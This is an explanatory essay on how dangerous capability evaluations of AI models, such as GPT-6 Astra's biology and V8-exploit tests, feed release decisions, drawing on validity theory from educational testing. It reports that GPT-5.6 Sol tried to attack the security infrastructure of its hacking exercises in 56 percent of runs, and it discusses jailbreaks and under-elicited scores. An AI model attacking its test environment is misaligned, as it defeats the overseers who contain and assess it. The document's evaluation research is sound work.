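# Judging dangerous capability evaluations by the decisions and incentives their results produce

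## What these evaluations measure and what their results decide

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. AI companies run most of them on their own models, and outside specialists and government bodies run some. Unlike ordinary benchmark results, their results are tied to decisions about whether to add safeguards (measures that limit misuse or theft of a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests), delay a release or restrict who gets access. A threshold is the level of capability at which a policy or law requires one of these steps.

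GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good running example because OpenAI published both the model's scores and what the company did in response.

### The kinds of test

The simplest kind of evaluation is a set of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements about it, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. On average, 36 expert virologists scored 22.1 percent. OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31 percent, about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and Astra scored 55.78 percent.

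An agent task gives the model a computer and a goal. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, contains 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the faulty source code, a short description and debugging tools, and must build a working attack. A grader checks for 16 steps of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

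Some trials compare people with and without a model. For example, sixty biology students might attempt the same harmless laboratory procedure, half with the model's help and half with only a search engine. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's "uplift". Such a trial comes closest to measuring what people fear, that someone will succeed who would otherwise have failed, but it takes far more time and money than a set of questions. OpenAI counts earlier laboratory trials of this sort among its evidence on biology, and it concedes that further trials could overturn the conclusion it drew from Astra's question sets.

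The same company documents also report tests of safeguards and conduct, which are easily mistaken for capability results. A safeguard test measures whether the protections hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement published two days before the release, reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on a set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts that attackers write to get round a model's refusals. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. A conduct test measures what a model does when it has the chance to misbehave. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. On OpenAI's account, Astra has more dangerous abilities than its predecessor but is also better guarded and better behaved.

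Safeguards can also distort a capability score. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory knowledge that people gain only by doing the work. The warning line is 80 percent. Astra answered 63.33 percent correctly, but it also refused many questions. OpenAI counts every refusal as a success because a model that refuses may well know the answer, and this rule alone raised Astra's score to 90 percent, above the warning line. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, calls the rule "a choice about which error to prefer" and objects that OpenAI does not distinguish it from its technical choices. She also calls it defensible, and it is, because if refusals counted as failures, a company could lower a model's danger rating just by training it to refuse, even though anyone with a working jailbreak could still get the knowledge.

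### Some terms from measurement

People who study school and psychological tests use the word "construct" for the ability a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score. In OpenAI's biology question sets, the construct is roughly skill at troubleshooting laboratory work. But OpenAI's threshold for rating a model "High" in biology is whether it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI links the two with what it calls a hypothesis, that hands-on laboratory skill is among the main things holding novices back. If that is wrong, even a perfect measurement of troubleshooting skill would be weak evidence of whether a model meets the threshold.

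Validity is how well the evidence supports the meaning people give to a score. On a broader view, it also covers how they use the score, an extension that measurement theorists have debated for decades. On either view, validity belongs to an interpretation rather than to the test itself. For example, Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench is fine as a record of what happened in the test, but it is a weaker measure of how well Astra can attack unfamiliar software, because the flaws were public and Astra may have seen them in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw in front of it and got in through a different published flaw that it recalled.

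OpenAI responded by building a second set from V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. These results are far better evidence than the 100 percent score. Another drawback of perfect scores is saturation, which means that once models reach the top of a test, it can no longer be used to tell them apart. OpenAI has retired two older cyber tests for this reason.

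Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. It includes using better prompts and tools, longer runs, and sometimes a "helpful-only" version of the model that lacks the usual training to refuse. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since someone with more patience or a better set-up might get more out of the model. This makes low scores harder to interpret than high ones. A high score shows that the model can do the task, unless it cheated or remembered the answer. A low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers stopped too soon.

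A high-stakes test, such as a school-leaving exam, is one whose result brings a reward or penalty to the test-takers or those responsible for them. An audit test is a second test of the same ability, with no stakes attached, used to check the first. OpenAI's newer set of V8 flaws partly serves as such a check because it guards against memorised answers. It is not a true audit test, because OpenAI ran both tests and used both results in the same decision.

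### How a result becomes a decision in late 2026

The decision in Astra's case depended on a company policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets different requirements for two levels of capability. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical level also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

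OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it had determined whether the model's cyber capabilities were Critical. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. On that basis alone, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and monitored every use of the model as an agent. By 1 September, after more benchmarks and expert assessments, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical and had delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks. It released the model two days later, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

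Developers also act on scores that fall below a threshold. To judge whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four prediction tasks. In one, the model studied 5,000 variants of a virus shell that researchers use to carry genes into cells, then predicted how well 1,100 others would package. OpenAI set the threshold at a rank correlation of 0.600, and Astra reached 0.528. Astra also missed the other three thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that the safeguards for the High level were enough. The company calls all four thresholds preliminary. It based three of them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting them was difficult.

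Almost all of this happened inside OpenAI. Outside organisations ran some tests, with SecureBio covering biology and Irregular covering cybersecurity. But an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of its board oversees the decision. The company also writes the rules and can change them. In August 2026 it was already preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

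Anthropic has similar decision-makers but looser rules about which tests count. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, describes itself as voluntary. It matches capability thresholds with protections, but since it was rewritten in February, it has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry and cannot promise to do alone. The policy does not fix in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's staff assess the evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. The decision then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and both must approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already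 pose.

Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need. These conditions matter more than the thresholds do for a reader who wants to know whether anyone independent has checked a result.

OpenAI has been moving in the same direction, from comparing a score with a threshold towards a written argument in which scores are one part of the evidence. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its ideal is a safety case, a full argument about risk like those that aviation and nuclear power rely on. A written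 argument can include evidence that a single score leaves out, but it also leaves more to the reader's judgement.

GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes these company policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves the testing to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The readers of a result therefore now include state officials and the public, and the result leads first to disclosure and checking. The law binds the companies it covers, but its stated purpose is to produce evidence for later policy, which is a more modest aim than deciding whether a particular model may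 go on sale.

Singer and colleagues count New York and Illinois among the states whose frameworks SB 53 inspired. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act starts from what companies find and report about their own models.

The European Union gives regulators more power to check a company's results. Its AI Act binds companies that provide general-purpose models, and those that sign the voluntary Code of Practice are presumed to comply with the relevant articles of the Act. Companies still run their own tests. But since 2 August 2026, as Martino Lena sets out, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures through its AI Office. It therefore does not have to take a company's score on trust. Lena worries that the Code names the stages at which companies must disclose information but lets them define what is relevant, so the AI Office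 may end up checking answers to questions that the companies chose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both sets of rules in a single document, which covers the models the company has released and, for some risks, those it uses only internally.

US Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order binds the agencies but not developers, and it states that this part should not be read as authorizing a licensing scheme.

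The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible gaps: developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Outsiders cannot tell how serious these gaps are. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House met its August deadline for the framework but would not disclose the contents. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy helps measurement because a developer cannot easily tune a model to a test it has never seen, but it also keeps everyone else from judging whether the threshold makes sense.

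It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) argues that the threat of more controls makes it risky for a developer to decline to take part.

In nearly all of these arrangements, the people who train a model, choose its tests and decide how much effort to put into drawing out its capabilities know roughly what a high or low score will trigger. Some would lose weeks of sales if the model crossed a threshold, while others might prefer that it did. Schools have decades of experience with how that kind of pressure affects test scores, and much of it is discouraging. What must be true for a result to justify a decision when everyone involved knows what the result will trigger?

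## Deciding whether bad consequences count against the test or only against its use

Designers of school and employment tests have argued about part of this question since the 1970s. Suppose a school uses a test to put a child in a special class, where she learns less than she would have elsewhere. Some theorists take that outcome as evidence against the test. Others reply that the test may be fine and that whoever acted on the score is responsible. For an AI evaluation, the answer affects whether to fix the test itself, the conditions under which people run it, or the policy attached to the result.

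American courts did much to start the argument. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) recounts two cases. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose employees for higher-level jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that scores were related to job performance. After *Griggs*, an employer could no longer defend a test just by showing that it measured intelligence well. A year after the ruling, a federal court in California stopped schools from using IQ tests to place Black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", where the curriculum did not prepare students to advance.

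### Messick's theory

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, developed the theory of validity that the field has debated ever since. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, Messick (1979) separated the scientific question of whether a test measures what people take it to measure from the ethical question of whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. Answering the ethical question requires looking at the social consequences of using the test. He counted both questions as part of validity.

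Messick's best-known definition, from 1989, describes validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support "inferences and actions based on test scores" (reproduced in Shepard's *Evaluating Test Validity*, 1993). Most of the dispute was over the word "actions". Earlier psychologists had often required much less of a valid test. J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that a test "is valid for anything with which it correlates".

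Messick set out the theory as a table. The version below gives his label for each cell and a corresponding question about a virology test for an AI model.

| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Construct validity: do the answers reflect skill at troubleshooting laboratory work? | Construct validity, plus relevance and utility: does that skill affect whether a novice could make a pathogen, and is the testing worth its cost? |
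| Consequences | Value implications: what does someone assume by calling the score a measure of danger? | Social consequences: what happens, intended or not, once the score can delay a release? |

Value implications are the least obvious part. Messick gives the example of a behaviour pattern that one psychologist might label "flexibility versus rigidity" and another "confusion versus consistency". The choice of label affects which evidence seems worth collecting. Shepard found the same problem in American kindergartens. The Gesell School Readiness Screening Test was supposed to measure "developmental maturity", a label that encouraged parents and teachers to think of a biological trait, which made it seem reasonable for a slow developer to wait a year. But the test closely resembled an IQ test, so some low scorers may have had fewer chances to learn, and teaching would make more sense for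 them than waiting.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two ways a score can go wrong. "Construct underrepresentation" means that the test covers too little of the ability. A cyber evaluation has this problem if it checks whether a model can exploit software flaws that testers point out, but not whether it can find them. "Construct-irrelevant variance" means that something other than the ability affects the scores. It can lower them, as when weak readers fail a history exam because its prose is difficult, or raise them, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. GPT-6 Astra's results may be distorted in both directions, since its refusals could hide laboratory knowledge and its memory of published V8 flaws could be mistaken for hacking skill.

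Messick also discusses scores that testers change to get a better social outcome, such as adjustments for minority groups in employment testing. He calls these adjustments controversial and insists that psychologists keep them separate from measurement, because an adjusted score no longer means what the original meant. OpenAI's rule of counting refusals as correct answers is an adjustment of this kind. The adjusted score suits a cautious decision, but it measures only an upper bound on Astra's knowledge, and the unadjusted score gives a rough lower bound.

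Messick counts harm against a test's validity only when it comes from one of the two flaws, though people sometimes cite him as if any bad result of testing made a test invalid. If a written test's reading demands keep a capable mechanic out of a job, the harm is a measurement problem. The harm is just as real when an accurate score keeps out someone who cannot do the work, but Messick treats it as a problem of social policy. Smolkowski, in *Social Consequences of Educational Measures*, similarly writes that unintended consequences can follow when scores capture only part of the construct or something unrelated to it.

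Messick was mostly thinking of people who would lose an opportunity because of a faulty test. A falsely low score on a dangerous capability evaluation makes a model look safer than it is, which often suits the developer, while the harm falls on outsiders who had no part in the testing. The developer may therefore have no reason to complain about the evaluation, unlike a pupil who gets an unfairly low mark on an exam.

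The condition also fits awkwardly with the 1989 definition. If validity covers actions, it is odd to treat a harmful action as a matter for social policy rather than validity just because the score behind it was accurate. The table partly resolves this by including relevance and utility in the evidence for using a test, so a use that brings no benefit can fail on those grounds even if the measurement is perfect. Messick also rejected the idea of a separate "consequential validity", arguing that values had always been part of testing and that he was only making them explicit. The controversy continued, and in 1998 he was still writing about its sources in *Test Validity*.

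### The objections and the replies

W. James Popham put his objection in the title of a 1997 article, *Consequential validity: Right concern — wrong concept*. In the same journal issue, William Mehrens gave the example of a man with a high reading on a PSA test, which doctors use to look for prostate cancer. Whether the reading accurately indicates cancer is a separate issue from what the treatment does to him, and Mehrens thought it "unwise" to confound the two. Cizek (2016) quotes the passage in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* and adds that confounding them is also "illogical".

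Messick could accept the PSA example, since the harm comes from the treatment and not from a flaw in the measurement. Shepard's work on kindergartens is a better challenge to his position. A school that uses a readiness test to hold children back is claiming that low scorers will do better if they wait. Supporting that claim requires evidence that children who waited did better than they would have otherwise, and a correlation between scores and later schoolwork is not enough. The studies that tested whether waiting helped found no academic benefit and some emotional harm. Schools kept using the tests, and researchers classified the studies as research on programme effects, as if they had no bearing on test validity.

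I mean the PSA example only looks clean because it leaves out what the doctor promised.

If a clinic offers the test on the promise that men who take it will live longer, evidence about treatment helps show whether that promise is true, but not whether the reading indicates cancer.

Shepard therefore wants validation to start from the question "What does the testing practice claim to do?" She compares it with the approval of a new drug, where the researcher must examine both the expected effects and the side effects. She thinks Messick's table was a mistake because it let researchers start in the first cell, with the meaning of the score, and never get to the consequences. She excludes from validity the price of a test and pure choices of values, such as whether every pupil should follow an academic curriculum. For an online exam, validation would cover whether an unfamiliar interface hides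 pupils' writing ability, but not whether a school can afford the computers.

Cizek prefers to ask separately what the scores mean and whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. He argues that evidence on one question cannot make up for missing evidence on the other. Even if a biology exam matches the curriculum perfectly, that alone does not justify denying a diploma to everyone who fails it. Finding that the exam kept more pupils in school would not show how well it matched the curriculum. His most practical objection is that nobody has ever produced the single integrated judgement that Messick's definition calls for.

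Shepard replies that Cizek should be looking for a programme of research rather than a single publication. One of her examples is a 1982 National Research Council panel, which Messick helped lead, on why minority children and boys were overrepresented in classes for pupils labelled mentally retarded. The panel reviewed research on the tests, the labels and the teaching, and concluded that no measure could be valid for placing children if the placements themselves did not work. This is a good answer to the charge that the job is impossible, but a weaker one to Cizek's logical point, because the panel did not combine the two kinds of evidence into one quantity. It found that a necessary claim about use had failed, and someone working through Cizek's two questions could have found the same thing.

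She argues more convincingly that nobody can choose the right evidence about a score without knowing how the score will be used. A test for placing people needs to be most precise near the pass mark, while a survey of a whole school system needs to cover more of the curriculum. Similarly, an AI test used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold must be precise near that threshold, while one used to rank models can be imprecise around any particular score.

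Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden take the narrowest position in *The concept of validity* (2004). They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, regardless of the test's consequences. In another paper, they treat when and how to use scores as an ethical question, separate from what validity means. Their definition is appealing because it makes testers explain how the ability produces the score, where before they might have accepted a correlation. But it is awkward to apply to AI "uplift", because the help a person gets depends on the person as well as the model, so uplift is not simply an attribute of the model that a set of questions could measure.

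Shepard agrees that testers need such an explanation, but objects that scores usually have several causes. If both intelligence and practice on similar questions raise scores on an intelligence test, surely the practice matters to whether the test is valid. Borsboom and his co-authors concede that a test can be valid in their sense without being unbiased or predicting anything. They accept this to keep the concept clear. But it is a serious drawback for anyone who has to rely on an evaluation, because a test might qualify as valid even if its scores could depend partly on a model's ability and partly on how hard the testers tried.

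Part of the dispute is over what "valid" should mean, as Newton and Shaw (2016) acknowledge in the title of *Disagreement over the best way to use the word 'validity'*. Shepard thinks the word matters because testing experts taught courts, parents and officials to rely on it. Most of those people take "valid" to mean that a test is adequate for its purpose, and she calls it a bait and switch to give them a narrower, technical assurance. Officials who read that a dangerous capability evaluation is "valid" could easily misunderstand the word in the same way.

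The profession's official position is closer to Shepard's. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, define validity in terms of support for "interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests". They list five sources of evidence: the content of the test, how people arrive at their answers, the test's internal structure, its relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. NAGB's *Evidence based on Consequences of Testing*, a set of slides from the board that oversees the US national school assessment, calls consequences the most controversial of the five. It quotes the 1999 edition of the *Standards*, which said that a fundamental purpose of validation is to find out whether a test's expected benefits appear. Cizek would keep the other four sources and consider consequences separately, alongside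 costs, alternatives and fairness, when judging whether the use is justified. Shepard claims only that experts who depart from a consensus should say so, not that the consensus must be right.

### A working rule for AI evaluations

For someone judging an AI evaluation, it is more useful to sort bad outcomes by cause than to settle on a definition. There are three cases:

1. The consequence exposes a flaw in the measurement.
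2. The stakes change how people or models behave, and so change what the score means.
3. The score is accurate, but the decision based on it does harm.

Everyone in the dispute, including those with the narrowest view of validity, has to accept the first two as evidence about the score.

In an invented example of an exposed flaw, a company gives a model 100 hacking tasks and sets its threshold at 40. The model solves 12, so the company releases it without extra safeguards. Two months later, criminals use it to break into several hospitals. Investigators discover that the testing software stopped every command after 30 seconds, although many of the attacks needed longer. When they remove the limit and rerun the test, the model solves 61 tasks.

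The time limit, not the break-ins, made the test invalid, but nobody noticed until the break-ins gave them a reason to look. Cizek accepts this kind of evidence and describes a similar case from the psychologist Robert Guion. In an experiment on how fast people could pack golf balls, the participants worked very close to the assembly line. Men, who on average had longer arms, were too cramped to work quickly, and their higher failure rate revealed that the test was partly measuring arm length. Cizek calls such cases rare, but they may be more common in AI evaluations, where a low score can easily come from poor tools or too little time.

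The harm alone would not have proved that the test was flawed. The company might have set its threshold too high, or the 12 tasks the model solved might have been enough for the criminals. The second run connects the break-ins to the time limit, because if the model had solved 12 tasks again, investigators would have had to look for another explanation.

As an example of changed behaviour, suppose a team normally spends three weeks on a biology evaluation, trying many prompts and tools on a version of the model without refusal training. The company then adopts a rule that any score above 50 percent delays release by six weeks. On the next model, the team spends three days and tests only the ordinary version, which scores 41 percent. Nobody has lied or altered a result. An outside group tests the same model the old way and gets 58 percent.

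The model's ability cannot have caused the 17-point difference, because the model was the same. The difference therefore does not measure the attribute under the causal definition that Borsboom and his co-authors favour. Cizek also has to count it against the test, since he lists the way people administer and score a test among the evidence for what its scores mean. A defender of the narrow view could fairly say that the shortened testing is the flaw and the delay rule only explains how it arose. But the rule is still the best reason to suspect the result, and because of it, evidence from before the rule may no longer apply. Cizek writes that the use of a score "typically" leaves its meaning unchanged, but Shepard cites a large body of research on high-stakes school tests in which the use did change the meaning. Rewriting the questions would not help much, because the team would have the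 same reason to cut the next test short.

An accurate score can also lead to a harmful decision. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on a well-run biology test with a threshold of 50 percent, and outside testers get the same result. The company responds by blocking every question about microbiology. Hospital laboratories lose a tool that helped them identify infections, while the people the company worried about switch to a rival's model with weaker protections.

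Nothing here counts against the score. Messick would call it a problem of social policy, and Cizek would say that the use was unjustified. If the company claimed that blocking these questions would reduce the risk, Shepard would probably go further and say that the testing practice failed to do what the company said it would. But all three could agree that the policy needs fixing, perhaps with a narrower filter. Making the test easier to pass would be a mistake, because the company would lose an accurate warning and still have a bad policy. Defending the policy on the grounds that the test is valid would be just as wrong.

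People on the narrow side have their own reason to take such harms seriously. Cizek warns that when nobody collects evidence about whether a use is justified, whoever is loudest and best funded decides. Smolkowski argues that users share responsibility with the test's developers for validating any new use. This would apply to a regulator that takes a score a company produced for its own release decision and uses it to set rules for a whole industry.

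One event can involve more than one of these problems, so the order of checking matters. The hospital laboratories might have suffered from a bad policy or from a test that wrongly put the model above the threshold. In the example, the outside testers had already ruled out the test error. Without their result, the company could have spent months redesigning its filters for a model that never needed them.

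## Writing out the argument from score to decision and pricing its errors

People who disagree about what "valid" means can still agree to write down every claim that connects a score to a decision. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), the measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed doing this before collecting any evidence. The professional *Standards* of the time told testers that more sources of evidence were better than fewer, and he thought this encouraged them to collect whatever evidence was easiest to get.

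Testers first write out each inference that leads from the test answers to the final decision, and the assumptions behind it. Then they look for evidence for or against those assumptions, starting with the most doubtful. Kane calls the chain of inferences the interpretive argument, but "use argument" is a plainer name because the chain ends in a use of the score.

Kane gives the example of a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. Some of the assumptions are easy to see: calculus requires algebra, the test measures the right algebra, and the pass mark is set correctly. But the college also assumes that the remedial course teaches the missing algebra, and that students who passed the test would gain little from that course. It assumes that preventing failures in calculus justifies running a second course, and that redesigning calculus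 to suit everyone would not be better. These further assumptions are not about the test itself, so improving its questions would not fix a remedial course that taught nothing. Kane expects most flaws to be in the assumptions, especially unstated ones, because errors of logic are easier to spot and fix.

Later accounts of the method sort the inferences into four steps. Scoring turns what someone did on the test into a number. Generalising treats that number as a sign of how they would do on other tasks of the same kind, on another day or with another marker. Extrapolating infers what they could do outside the test from how they do on test tasks, and deciding chooses an action based on that inference.

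### A biological weapons threshold, step by step

Suppose a company's threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. Its evidence is a set of questions about laboratory problems, like those OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra. The model scores below the warning line, and the company wants to release it without extra safeguards. The use argument would look something like this:

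| Step | What the company assumes | What would defeat the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The answer key is right, and a wrong answer means that the model did not know | Virologists dispute the key, or a version of the model without refusal training scores much higher |
| Generalising | The model would do about as badly on new questions, and with better prompts and tools | Another team gets a much higher score out of the same model |
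| Extrapolating | A model that cannot solve these problems on paper cannot give a novice much help in a laboratory | Novices who use the model succeed at laboratory work much more often than novices who do not |
| Deciding | The warning line is in the right place, and safeguards on a model below it would cost more than they are worth | Experts show that a lower score is already dangerous, or safeguards turn out to be so cheap that even a small risk justifies them |

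There is good evidence that the second step can fail badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a set of hacking tests on which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5 percent of one class of software flaws. When another project gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them over several attempts. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound for the same reason, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that more testing of the current kind cannot give an upper bound. For decisions about misuse, though, a company only needs to know what an attacker could get out of the model, not the most it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle find this out if they were better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities.

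The third step works differently for high and low scores. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a low score is reassuring only if a model needs the tested skill to do harm. If the model could help in some other way, such as by finding the novice a simpler method with less to go wrong, a low score on troubleshooting would prove little. A high score is alarming only if the skill is enough, or nearly enough, to make a real difference to a novice. Either claim could be true without the other, so a company should write one use argument for clearing a model and another for raising an alarm, even when both start from the same questions.

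*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adds that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what testers measured. If a system can solve International Math Olympiad problems, it is reasonable to expect that it can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but much less reasonable to say that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, the claim "this model scored below most virologists" needs little more than a sound answer key, while "this model cannot help a novice make a weapon" needs all four steps.

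Besides construct validity and the consequences of testing, which Messick's theory already covers, Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether the questions cover the relevant cases (content validity), whether the result holds in other settings (external validity), and whether the score agrees with an accepted standard or predicts a real outcome (criterion validity). For biological weapons, criterion validity is the hardest to establish, because nobody can ethically compare test scores with success at making a weapon. Researchers have to substitute harmless laboratory work, which adds another assumption. Salaudeen and colleagues also warn in a footnote that a perfect measurement can still lead to an invalid claim if the threshold does not fit the context or the consequences of getting it wrong. OpenAI's four thresholds for Critical biology, which it called preliminary, are vulnerable to this problem.

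Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions that evaluations of existing models rely on. One comes before scoring: that someone has thought of all the relevant ways a model could cause harm. The other two are that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones and that testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They list seven more for predictions about future models. For example, a company that tests for early warning signs assumes that those signs appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for its next round of tests to catch them.

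Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have independent experts review the justifications, and stop development if any justification is missing or inadequate. Publication and review are good ideas whether or not one accepts the rule for stopping. But Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified well, so the rule would stop development whatever a model scored. Some people want that outcome, but they would need to argue for it on other grounds, since the test results would not affect the decision. The proposal also requires the assumptions to hold with "very high probability", and how high that should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

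### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic had to make a decision of this kind without knowing whether its new model had crossed the threshold for stricter protections, which its policy at the time called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. A model would cross the threshold if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

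According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had found that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below this threshold. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was above the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it released the model with the ASL-3 protections.

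The policy made this the natural choice because it required the protections for any model that reached the threshold and for any model that Anthropic had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. An unclear result therefore triggered the protections. If the policy had required them only for models that Anthropic had shown to be above the threshold, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 without them on the same evidence.

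The main protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan requests and answers to block a narrow range of harmful content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, harder to steal. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow a thief because the weights are a very large file.

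Anthropic's advisers thought that a novice attacker would need help over a long, failure-prone project and would keep coming back to the model. The classifiers therefore mainly target "universal" jailbreaks, which work reliably on many requests, and are not meant to hide single facts that anyone can look up. This view of the attacker is another assumption in the use argument. If a decision is based on it, questions about isolated facts would be poor evidence, and a long conversation with an expert tester would be better.

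Anthropic needed safeguards that would stop people who would otherwise have succeeded, just as Kane's college needs a remedial course that works. Its evidence came from people it had invited to break the safeguards. They found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company says it found fixes for them. Anthropic expected the classifiers to need moderately more computing and to block some legitimate requests by mistake, and it offered exemptions to vetted users. It said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

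### The zone of ambiguity

The uncertainty remained nine months later, when Anthropic (2026) described biology as a "zone of ambiguity" in the post announcing the third version of its policy. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't enough to make a strong argument that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results.

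Anthropic does not name the trial, but it is probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had reported six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found. The trial is the best public evidence on whether an AI model helps novices with laboratory work.

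The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI alongside the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models, which included Claude Opus 4, ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was harmless. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people assessing the samples did not know which group each came from.

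The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

Most of the other results, though, leaned in the AI group's favor. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

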